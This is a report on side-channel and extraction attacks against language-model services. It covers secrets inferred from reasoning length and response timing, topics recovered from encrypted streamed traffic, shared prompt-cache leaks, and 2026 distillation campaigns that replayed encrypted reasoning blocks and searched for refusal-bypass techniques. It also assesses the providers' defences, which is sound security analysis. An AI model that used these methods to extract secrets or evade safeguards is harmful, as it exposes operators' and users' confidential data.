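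Green's requests made the amount of hidden reasoning depend on one bit of the secret at a time. If the bit was 1, the model calculated a long checksum in its reasoning, and if it was 0, the model did much less. The visible reply was the same in both cases. This did not break the model's instructions, which forbade it to disclose the secret but not to think about it.

Green ran ten trials for each of the eight bits and sorted them by whether the reasoning was short or long, which was enough to recover the planted secret. Green then repeated the experiment using only the time before the model replied and got a very similar signal, so the method should also work through most chat windows.

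The result shows that the channel exists but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. Green published charts without an error rate. Green had also planted the secret, and so knew that it existed and where it was. The model also complied, carrying out a calculation that Green calls absurd and that served only to expose the bit. A model that treated such a calculation as disclosure would refuse to do it.

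The method is also slow. Green used 80 requests to recover eight bits. At that rate, a random 16-character password made of letters and digits would take about 950 requests, and a 3,000-character system prompt, at eight bits per character, would take 240,000. The airline's cap is more exposed because it is short. If it is a whole number of dollars below 1,000, it holds about ten bits and would take about 100 requests to recover.

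Anthropic saw no security implications in Green's side channel, as with the replays. That view is more defensible for the side channel, which revealed at most one bit per request, and only about something Green already knew to ask for, while a replay could expose an entire trace. But an operator that relies on a model to protect a short number has reason to take the side channel seriously.

### Ordinary tasks, model routing and safety checks

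Most research on timing leaks in language models concerns other people's conversations. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known attacks into three types, which exploit shared caches, the size of network packets and methods for speeding up generation. None of them depends on the length of a model's hidden reasoning.

The closest evidence on ordinary tasks comes from visible output. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) had models sort texts into one of two classes, such as positive or negative, and explain the choice. Explanations for one class tended to be longer, so their length was a clue to the model's choice. When the prompt included examples that exaggerated this difference, an observer could identify GPT-4o's choice from the token count 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using response time measured over the internet,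 the figure was 74.7%.

The drop is expected because response time tracks token count poorly on a busy commercial service. The correlation between the two was at least 0.987 for models running on the researchers' own machine, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o. Green's signal was probably still detectable despite this kind of noise because the difference in workload was so large.

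Zhang and colleagues also describe an untested risk that is closer to the airline's case. An application may check a user's text against rules in its system prompt and explain each violation. The explanation would be longer when the text broke more rules, so its length would reveal something about rules the user had never seen. The length of hidden reasoning could reveal the same thing even if every refusal used identical wording. The strength of this effect is hard to predict because hidden reasoning also varies in length for many unrelated reasons.

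Token counts might also reveal which model answered. Some services send easy requests to a cheaper model without telling the user. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested models on wildfire tasks at their default settings and recorded median reasoning-token counts of zero for Claude models, 0 to 55 for GPT-6 Astra and 197 to 1,158 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the task. Differences that large would make a switch easy to notice, although *AI4Fire* cautions that a reported zero does not prove that a model did no reasoning. The intervals between tokens are another clue. *NetEcho* (2025) cites research that used them to tell models apart.

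Safety checks take time too. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, separate models that screen requests or answers. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), simple classifiers took less than a tenth of a second, while checks by models that reasoned took up to 8.6 seconds. Both papers treat the delay as a drawback, and neither tests whether users could learn anything from it. A check that runs only on suspicious requests could reveal to users that they had triggered it, even if the answer looked normal, whereas one that slows every request equally would reveal little.

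### What it would cost to blur the signals

Better encryption would not close this channel, as Green points out. Encryption hides the trace's content but not its length. Binding a block to its conversation would not help either, because an attacker does not need to read the block. Even if a provider kept all reasoning on its own servers and sent no block, the token count and response time would still be visible.

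Removing the token count would make it harder for customers to check their bills and plan their requests. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjust that figure as they learn how many their requests use. *FlashProve-Next* includes a mode in which the API withholds full usage figures. This hides the exact token count, but users could still estimate it by timing the response.

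Rounding the count would be a milder change. In September 2025, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* noticed that GPT-5's reasoning counts rose in steps of 64, and suspected that OpenAI was obscuring the true figures. This was one user's guess about one model, and according to OpenAI's current guide, the usage report gives the exact number. If the provider always rounded up, steps of 64 would charge customers for at most 63 extra tokens per request. They would hide small differences, but not one of several hundred tokens. If the steps were large enough to hide a long calculation, the bill for a short one would no longer reflect the tokens it used.

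Padding makes every output look as long as the longest. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much this would slow translation, where the number of tokens reveals the language. Delaying faster responses to match the slowest language added an average of 93% to response times for one model and about 13% for two others. Hidden reasoning would need far more padding because its length varies so much. Padding a 300-token trace to 30,000 tokens, for example, would make it 100 times as long. A provider could fill the encrypted block with blank data instead of running the model for longer, but it would still have to decide what to charge. A flat price per request would hide the count, but customers with easy questions would subsidize those with hard ones.

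A server can disguise its response times without extra computing. *Mirage* (2026), a defense for shared caches, uses the fact that a client sees only when a response arrives. The server can hold back a finished response and work on other requests in the meantime. The same method could disguise hidden reasoning, but users would wait longer. If some refund decisions take a minute of reasoning, hiding the difference completely means making every passenger wait a minute. Random delays would be shorter on average, but an attacker could average them out with more measurements.

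A provider would also have to obscure all the signals at once. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes two defenses for web traffic, one that evened out packet lengths and another that added random delays. Later attacks broke both by combining several signals. Rounding the token count without also disguising the size of the encrypted block would achieve very little.

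Telling the model to write a fixed amount is an easy defense but an unreliable one. When Zhang and colleagues asked for explanations of 60 words, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on Google's Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%. These explanations were visible, and a model may have less control over the length of its hidden reasoning.

The most direct remedy is to keep the model from reasoning about the secret at all. Green suggests that models would have to apply a policy check before they start reasoning, but concedes that the check itself often requires reasoning. A model that checks whether questions touch on a secret may take longer to answer the ones that do. Instructions are unlikely to be enough, since Otroshi Shahreza found that telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning had no significant effect.

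Turning reasoning off would remove the signal, but it can make other leaks worse. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, Qwen3 8B disclosed protected records in 55% of its answers without reasoning and 42% with it. Two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject requests to turn reasoning off.

Operators can instead watch for the repeated requests that a slow leak requires. *Mirage* uses this approach for caches, where each probe yields at most a few bits, so an attacker has to send many. A passenger who asks nearly the same question 80 times is easy to notice, and a limit on such requests would barely affect anyone else. The limit would protect a long password much better than it would protect the airline's cap, because a patient person could work out the cap over several weeks or from several accounts.

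## What encrypted traffic and shared caches reveal

A passenger can work out the airline's secret cap on compensation from response times, and people outside the conversation can learn the passenger's own secrets in similar ways. If the passenger asks for a refund over airport Wi-Fi, the network's operator and the internet provider can both record the encrypted traffic. Other customers of the AI provider may also learn something about the conversation, because their requests may run on the same machines.

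### What encryption leaves visible

Most chat applications stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, adds a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so an eavesdropper can subtract that amount to get the length of the text. If the server sends one token at a time, an eavesdropper sees "Your refund is approved" as pieces of 4, 7, 3 and 9 characters, counting spaces. Many short phrases fit that pattern, but far fewer sensible answers fit a pattern several hundred tokens long.

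In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reported that many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had leaked token lengths in this way. They trained a language model to write plausible sentences that matched the lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a review of research on encrypted AI traffic. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of filler to each token.

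Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showed that the timing of the pieces can leak information too. Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses together. Predictable text comes out faster because more of the guesses are right. Carlini and Nasr found that someone watching the network could use these differences in speed to tell prompts apart and, in some active attacks, to recover sensitive information.

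### Whisper Leak and the search for one topic

A government that monitors a network may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this. They wrote 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money laundering questions from packet sizes and arrival times, and tested them on phrasings that were not in the training data.

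The researchers scored the classifiers on precision and recall together. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and its lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%. Google's Gemini models sent text in larger batches, and their timing was slightly more informative than their packet sizes.

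Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than is realistic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results for traffic in which only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. They estimated that an eavesdropper could identify 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and 50% for eight of those models.

*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the study, cautions that these precision figures are projections. A few false alarms would also lower them sharply. A classifier that catches a fifth of such rare conversations has to check about 50,000 conversations to find one. If it wrongly flagged only one conversation in 10,000, it would raise five false alarms for each correct one. The study's 11,716 background questions were too few to establish an error rate much lower than that. For OpenAI's o1-mini,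 projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%.

The choice of topic probably made the task easier, too. Questions about money laundering law differ a lot from typical Quora questions, and a classifier might struggle to tell them from questions about tax fraud. But an eavesdropper could also do better than the researchers by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations. When McDonald and Bar Or gathered more data for one model, their classifiers were still improving when they stopped adding it.

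The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. iTnews, in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, reported no indication that anyone had used the attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because providers can't detect an eavesdropper who only records traffic.

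### NetEcho and the applications that providers do not control

A provider's fix may not protect the airline's passengers. *NetEcho*, from October 2025, examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chat applications that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A business like the airline receives text through the API and streams it again to its own users, often one token at a time. The passenger's connection is exposed even if the provider disguises the traffic to the airline's server.

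*NetEcho* also tries to recover more than the topic. The eavesdropper first uses the application as an ordinary customer to collect sample conversations and the traffic they produce. Language models then use the samples that best match the victim's traffic to write a likely prompt and answer. The table shows results for medical and legal questions: how often the attack identified the right topic out of ten, and how closely the reconstructed answers matched the originals character by character, where 1 is a perfect match.

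| Application | Topic identified (medical / legal) | Match with the real answer (medical / legal) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web chatbot | 98% / 93% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| Web chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92% / 89% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o API, usually two tokens per packet | 73% / 81% | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Best-matching samples, before reconstruction | – | 0.32 / 0.42 |

The chatbot built on GPT-4o is the most similar to the airline's assistant. The API sent tokens in pairs, which made the chatbot's answers much harder to reconstruct but did much less to conceal their topic.

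The paper's headline success rate of 95% is based on a low threshold. An attack counted as successful if the recovered prompt and answer were at least 50% similar to the originals. The samples that the attack started from already averaged about 69% similarity on the medical data and 52% on the legal data across the paper's three measures. The medical prompts followed a fixed questionnaire, so they were much alike. A passenger's own account of a missed flight would be harder to reconstruct. Packet sizes also can't distinguish one six-digit booking number from another.

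The attack is fairly cheap to run. The researchers recovered 1,200 conversations for about $55 in API fees, plus time on their own graphics processors. Extending the attack to 100 legal topics cost about $1,000 in API fees.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both very exposed and unusually hard to protect:

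| Defense | How it works | Eavesdropper's score, before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of random length to each piece | 97.5% to 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Decoy packets | Inserts fake pieces at random moments | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked better on most other models, where sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk in simulations. It isn't reliable, though, since the eavesdropper still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about four tokens at a time.

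OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Microsoft says its version reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. That could be true even with a score of 92.9%, because a small drop in the score can ruin a search for a rare topic. In the main test, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. Precision that low would defeat someone searching a whole country's traffic. It offers less protection to a person who is already one of a few suspects, because the eavesdropper then has far fewer innocent conversations to rule out.

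How well padding works also depends on how the model generates text. In *NetEcho*'s simulations, padding hid packet lengths and left only the number of tokens that arrived together. The attack's accuracy on medical topics fell from 92% to 11% for the GPT-4o chatbot, about the same as guessing. For DeepSeek's chatbot it fell only from 98% to 73%, because DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens at once and the size of each burst depends on the text. Adding up to 20% more packets as decoys lowered accuracy by only about 2% on average.

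Padding protects AI agents less well, because each task has its own pattern of requests and pauses. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as bargaining and fixing software. Their classifier identified the task about 86% of the time. Without information about the amount of data sent, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The agents ran on the researchers' own server and their traffic was not disguised, so these figures apply to unprotected systems.

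A server could send packets of equal size at a constant rate, which would give strong protection but waste bandwidth and slow down the answers. It could also send each answer whole instead of streaming it. An eavesdropper would then see only the answer's total size and the time it took, but the user couldn't start reading until the answer was finished. Microsoft suggests that users worried about the leak choose non-streamed answers, use a VPN and avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

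### The silent pause while a model reasons

Hiding a model's reasoning probably helps protect the passenger from an eavesdropper. A streamed reasoning trace could add thousands of packets, some carrying a second copy of the passenger's medical details. If the trace stays on the provider's server, the eavesdropper sees a pause instead of those packets. The length of the pause also reveals something, as it does to someone questioning the model, but a single duration should reveal much less than thousands of packet sizes. This is an inference, since neither *Whisper Leak* nor *NetEcho* compared the same model with its reasoning shown and hidden.

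The *Whisper Leak* results show that hiding the reasoning trace does not stop an eavesdropper from identifying the topic. The eavesdropper scored 98.9% on o1-mini, which hides its reasoning, and 99.4% on DeepSeek's own service for its R1 model, which shows it. Both models streamed their answers, which were evidently enough to identify the topic. Using timing alone, the eavesdropper scored at most 64.6% on o1-mini, so the pause was a poor clue to this topic, if the recordings captured it at all.

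Other features of hidden reasoning may undo some of the benefit. A streamed reasoning summary produces its own packets. The size of an encrypted reasoning block sent between the provider and the airline's server may also reveal the length of the trace more precisely than the pause does. Someone monitoring the airline's network might see that connection, but nobody on the airport Wi-Fi would.

### When a fast response reveals someone else's prompt

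The other kind of observer is a fellow customer. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer, so providers save time by storing the results in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses the stored results for that part, and the answer starts sooner. The airline benefits a great deal because every request begins with the same long system prompt.

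If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, a fast response can show that someone else recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They sent long strings of random letters from one account, then checked whether prompts with the same opening got faster responses when sent from another account. No other customer would have sent those strings, so a consistent speedup had to come from a shared cache.

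Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within a customer's organization, as the companies had documented. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or correcting their documentation.

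A shared cache is much better at confirming a guess than at revealing unknown text. A guess has to match the cached text from the first token, so an attacker must already know everything that comes before the secret. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed, because they could not reliably detect one more matching token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, since each guess is itself cached and may speed up the next attempt. They warn that forms with blanks for personal details may be easier targets, because the attacker can know all the surrounding text.

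Laboratory tests support that warning. *Mirage* ran published attacks on its authors' own server. One attack found the first token of a hidden name among 467 candidates 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% of the time on a model with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache match saves more time and is easier to notice. The server handled one request at a time, which made the signal clearer than it would be on a busy commercial service.

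Customers can end up sharing a cache again when a business resells access. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept different customers' caches apart when accessed directly. But OpenRouter, a reseller, sent its users' requests through its own accounts by default, so each provider treated all those users as one customer. When one OpenRouter user repeated another's text, the cache produced a match in every test at Groq and in 4.8% of tests at OpenAI. Detecting a match often didn't require measuring response times, because the usage report stated how many tokens had come from the cache. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own account keys. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but the paper doesn't record a fix.

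The airline is in a similar position because all its passengers reach the model through one account. Separating caches by account protects the airline from other businesses but not its passengers from one another.

### Delaying responses or separating caches

*Mirage* hides matches in a shared cache by adding delays, but only when someone appears to be testing one guess after another. In its experiments, a normal request for sensitive text took about 150 milliseconds to produce its first token, and a request during an attack took 418. With the delays, the published attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time.

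Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found a basic problem with this approach. When the server skips work for one request, it gets to the requests waiting behind it sooner. An attacker can therefore detect cached text by timing other requests of their own, even if the provider delays the response that used the cache. They measured success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus the chance of giving that answer when it wasn't. Replaying real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity, they scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The same problem should affect *Mirage*, because its server deliberately uses the saved time to process other requests.

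Random delays can obscure this signal, but they have to be long. To reduce the score to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. These delays were 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved, so customers would have had faster responses without the cache or the delays.

Separate caches remove the source of the leak, but the server must then repeat work that customers could have shared. In *Mirage*'s tests, separation increased the typical wait for the first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Gu and colleagues expected separation to reduce performance only modestly, because two customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Both may be right, since the effect depends on how much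 text customers' prompts have in common.

Two proposed defenses would keep some cache sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) isolates only the text that looks sensitive. This depends on recognizing sensitive text, and up to 2% of secrets still leaked in *Mirage*'s tests. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) ties each cache entry to the user who created it and reports that some reuse between users can remain.

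Sun and Xiao prove that no design can avoid the trade-off entirely. If a customer's requests run faster because of text that someone else sent, the speed reveals that the text was in the cache. A cache that leaks nothing can still save the provider money, but it can't use one customer's text to speed up another's answers. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another, and they recommend that whoever knows the users set the boundaries. In the airline example, the airline would tell the provider which requests come from different passengers. The passengers could still safely share the cached system prompt, which is the same for all of them, as long as the provider kept their messages apart.

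## Extraction campaigns and the providers' defences

Unlike an eavesdropper, a company that collects a rival's reasoning traces for training has to send requests that the provider can see. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described several such large campaigns, named the companies they held responsible and published figures on how well their new defenses worked. Outsiders can check little of this because the providers hold the underlying records.

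### What the providers saw

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

According to Anthropic, most of these exchanges had little to do with hidden reasoning. MiniMax used over 13 million exchanges to target Claude's skill at programming and using tools. In some of its more than 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces useful training text but not a copy of the hidden trace. Moonshot, which had over 3.4 million exchanges, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, but only in a later phase.

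By September reasoning had become a main target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Had Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions |
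| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Replayed blocks in the same way |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Recorded traces, then had Claude clean them up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Reran its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, over 11 times the February figure. The campaigns probably grew, but Anthropic had also been improving its detection, and the counts don't show how much of the increase came from each.

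The exchange counts are also a poor guide to how much reasoning anyone obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. These exchanges might have served customers, supplied training data or both. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had.

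On September 30 OpenAI described a smaller campaign that also used replay. OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and stresses that nobody broke its encryption or got into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users, on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

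OpenAI called the method novel, but Matthew Green had publicly described replay about a month before the campaign began. OpenAI had been unable to reproduce the flaw, which someone with more time and a stronger motive then used at scale.

Google has reported similar activity against Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

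### Who was responsible

A provider can detect coordinated requests from thousands of accounts without knowing who controls them. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution of the February cases, based on evidence that included network addresses, payment methods, request metadata and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

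The evidence is fairly specific, and it would be odd for all of it to be coincidence. But Anthropic only described the evidence and did not release it. The policy researcher Toner (2026) was careful on this point when she testified to a Senate committee in April, referring to interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind a campaign. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there use proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false identities and rent out the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The total traffic attributed to one company could therefore include requests from another company or from ordinary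 developers.

OpenAI offered less support for its claim. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence and said it was withholding further information for security reasons. Publishing that information would indeed help later campaigns avoid leaving the same clues. Anthropic's finding that Moonshot was replaying blocks against Claude in the same months makes OpenAI's claim more believable, but the two companies exchange information and have similar commercial interests, so their claims aren't fully independent.

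Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US government's version of the allegations on September 9. The ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Its statement came a day before Anthropic's September report and three weeks before OpenAI's, so it doesn't address the evidence in either.

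The ministry's point about the technique has support in the American industry. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed APIs a long-standing grey area, citing the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models, and xAI, which distilled from OpenAI. This is a good argument against treating distillation itself as theft, but it doesn't address the charge of fraud. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese campaigns also used stolen credit cards and other people's API keys.

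### Refusals and classifiers

A model trained to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning has to judge from the conversation whether a user wants the trace or just an explanation, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. Attackers can search for these mistakes. According to Anthropic, one lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would work. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had succeeded. Even a model that resists 99% of techniques therefore has only modest protection against an attacker who can find the other 1% and reuse them many times.

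Classifiers don't depend on the judgment of the model that answers. Anthropic uses them to look for extraction attempts, and when the company is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts that sent them.

A classifier that checks one request at a time will miss campaigns whose requests look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any business might write, asking for expert data analysis backed by complete and transparent reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore also searches for patterns across accounts. Attackers can make those patterns harder to detect by spreading their requests across many accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted, the suspicious users averaged four matching prompts each over the two days for which there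 are figures.

OpenAI also screens what its models write. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that classifiers now check the text a model sends to an outside tool before the developer's program receives it. This closes, or at least narrows, the route Qu and colleagues used to obtain their near-exact copies through tool calls. An advantage of output classifiers is that they can detect leaked reasoning regardless of how the user got it.

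Reasoning that was never hidden is harder for providers to block. Luo and colleagues got models to reason in visible text from the start, and that text can be nearly as useful as the hidden trace. No clear line separates it from the thorough explanations customers pay for, so a provider that blocks such reasoning will also block some of those explanations.

### Preserved thinking

With Anthropic's "preserved thinking", when a program sends back an encrypted reasoning block, the API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the preceding messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. The check doesn't depend on what the user asks for. If the airline's program changed its system prompt halfway through a refund case, the check would fail and the API would return an error.

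Anthropic introduced the check because altering the earlier conversation is a common way to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead of returning an error, and Claude then answers without them. OpenAI has a similar rule, but its API drops the reasoning automatically, according to O'Shei.

A second restriction concerns accounts. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the block. Here is how the two checks apply:

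| Model | Conversation check, accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The conversation check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Exempting older accounts on four of the six models spares established customers from rewriting their software, but it also lets attackers avoid the check by using those accounts. Proxy services already use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and many of those companies must have opened their accounts before the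 end of August. Anthropic seems to regard the exemption as temporary, since it doesn't apply to the newest models.

Under the account check, the API discards any block that comes from an unlinked account and continues without an error. This protects people whose logs have leaked. It also makes a ban more damaging, because a banned distiller can no longer move the blocks it collected to a new account.

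Against requests made in the original, unaltered conversation, the provider still has to rely on the model's refusal and the classifiers.

### Bans, identity checks and charges

Banning one account at a time achieves little against a proxy service. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that within hours new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and act against all of them together. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes whole networks and bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer.

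When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Bans still make extraction slower and more expensive, which OpenAI says is its aim. But the number of banned accounts doesn't show how well enforcement is working, because it could also rise if attackers open more accounts.

Anthropic can also require identity checks from accounts that show signs of reselling access or operating from unsupported countries. A key stolen from a company that has already verified its identity might still pass the check. Some buyers never need an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the accused companies, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through third-party applications. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. People use such services to ask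 their own questions, so a system that looks for unnatural requests would not flag theirs.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic can charge for a request it blocks, even though the customer gets no response. This makes trial and error less attractive, since someone testing 12,000 techniques would also pay for the failures. But if the account runs on a stolen card or key, its owner is billed instead.

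### What the figures measure

Both companies have published large improvements, OpenAI from laboratory tests and Anthropic from observed campaigns.

| Company | What it measured | Share of what | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extraction of reasoning from earlier requests | Attacks in its own tests | 54.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.2% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OpenAI | Extraction of reasoning from the current request | Attacks in its own tests | 22.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
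| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | The amount before the new defenses | 100% | About 1% to 10% |
| Anthropic | False alarms by its classifiers | Not specified | – | Under 0.1% |

OpenAI's figures accompany its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026. Several outlets reported the first pair of figures. DoNews, a Chinese news site, is the source for the second pair, in a brief written by a language model, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

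The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of about 25. The difference makes sense because the API can drop old reasoning when someone tampers with an earlier conversation, which leaves the model nothing to repeat. It can't drop the reasoning for the current request, because the model needs it to write the answer. Extraction from the current request was the less successful attack against the old model, but it is the more successful one against the new model.

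OpenAI chose the attacks, in which six AI models took turns trying to talk the defending model into revealing its reasoning. Attacks chosen this way can cover every weakness OpenAI knows about and still miss others. OpenAI's August repair against replay missed one in the same way, leaving context compaction exposed.

The figures are also averages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) points out. If the six attackers counted equally, an average of 0.9% could mean that all six nearly always failed, or that five always failed and the sixth succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second case, a real attacker would use the sixth attacker's method.

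How far attackers have adapted to a defense matters as much as their number. Qu and colleagues, for example, regained some of their success against a protective instruction after adjusting their attack. A success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra measured within weeks of its release is an early result, because rival developers have had little time to study the new defenses and can keep trying for longer than a test suite runs.

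Retrying also helps an attacker. If each attempt were independent, a 0.9% success rate would give an even chance of getting a trace after 77 attempts, and a 0.2% rate after about 350. Few people would make that many attempts for one trace, but a campaign on the scale of Alibaba's, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would still get close to 6,000 traces a day at 0.2%. OpenAI would presumably notice a campaign that large long before the day was over, so the low success rate and the account bans together protect traces better than either does alone.

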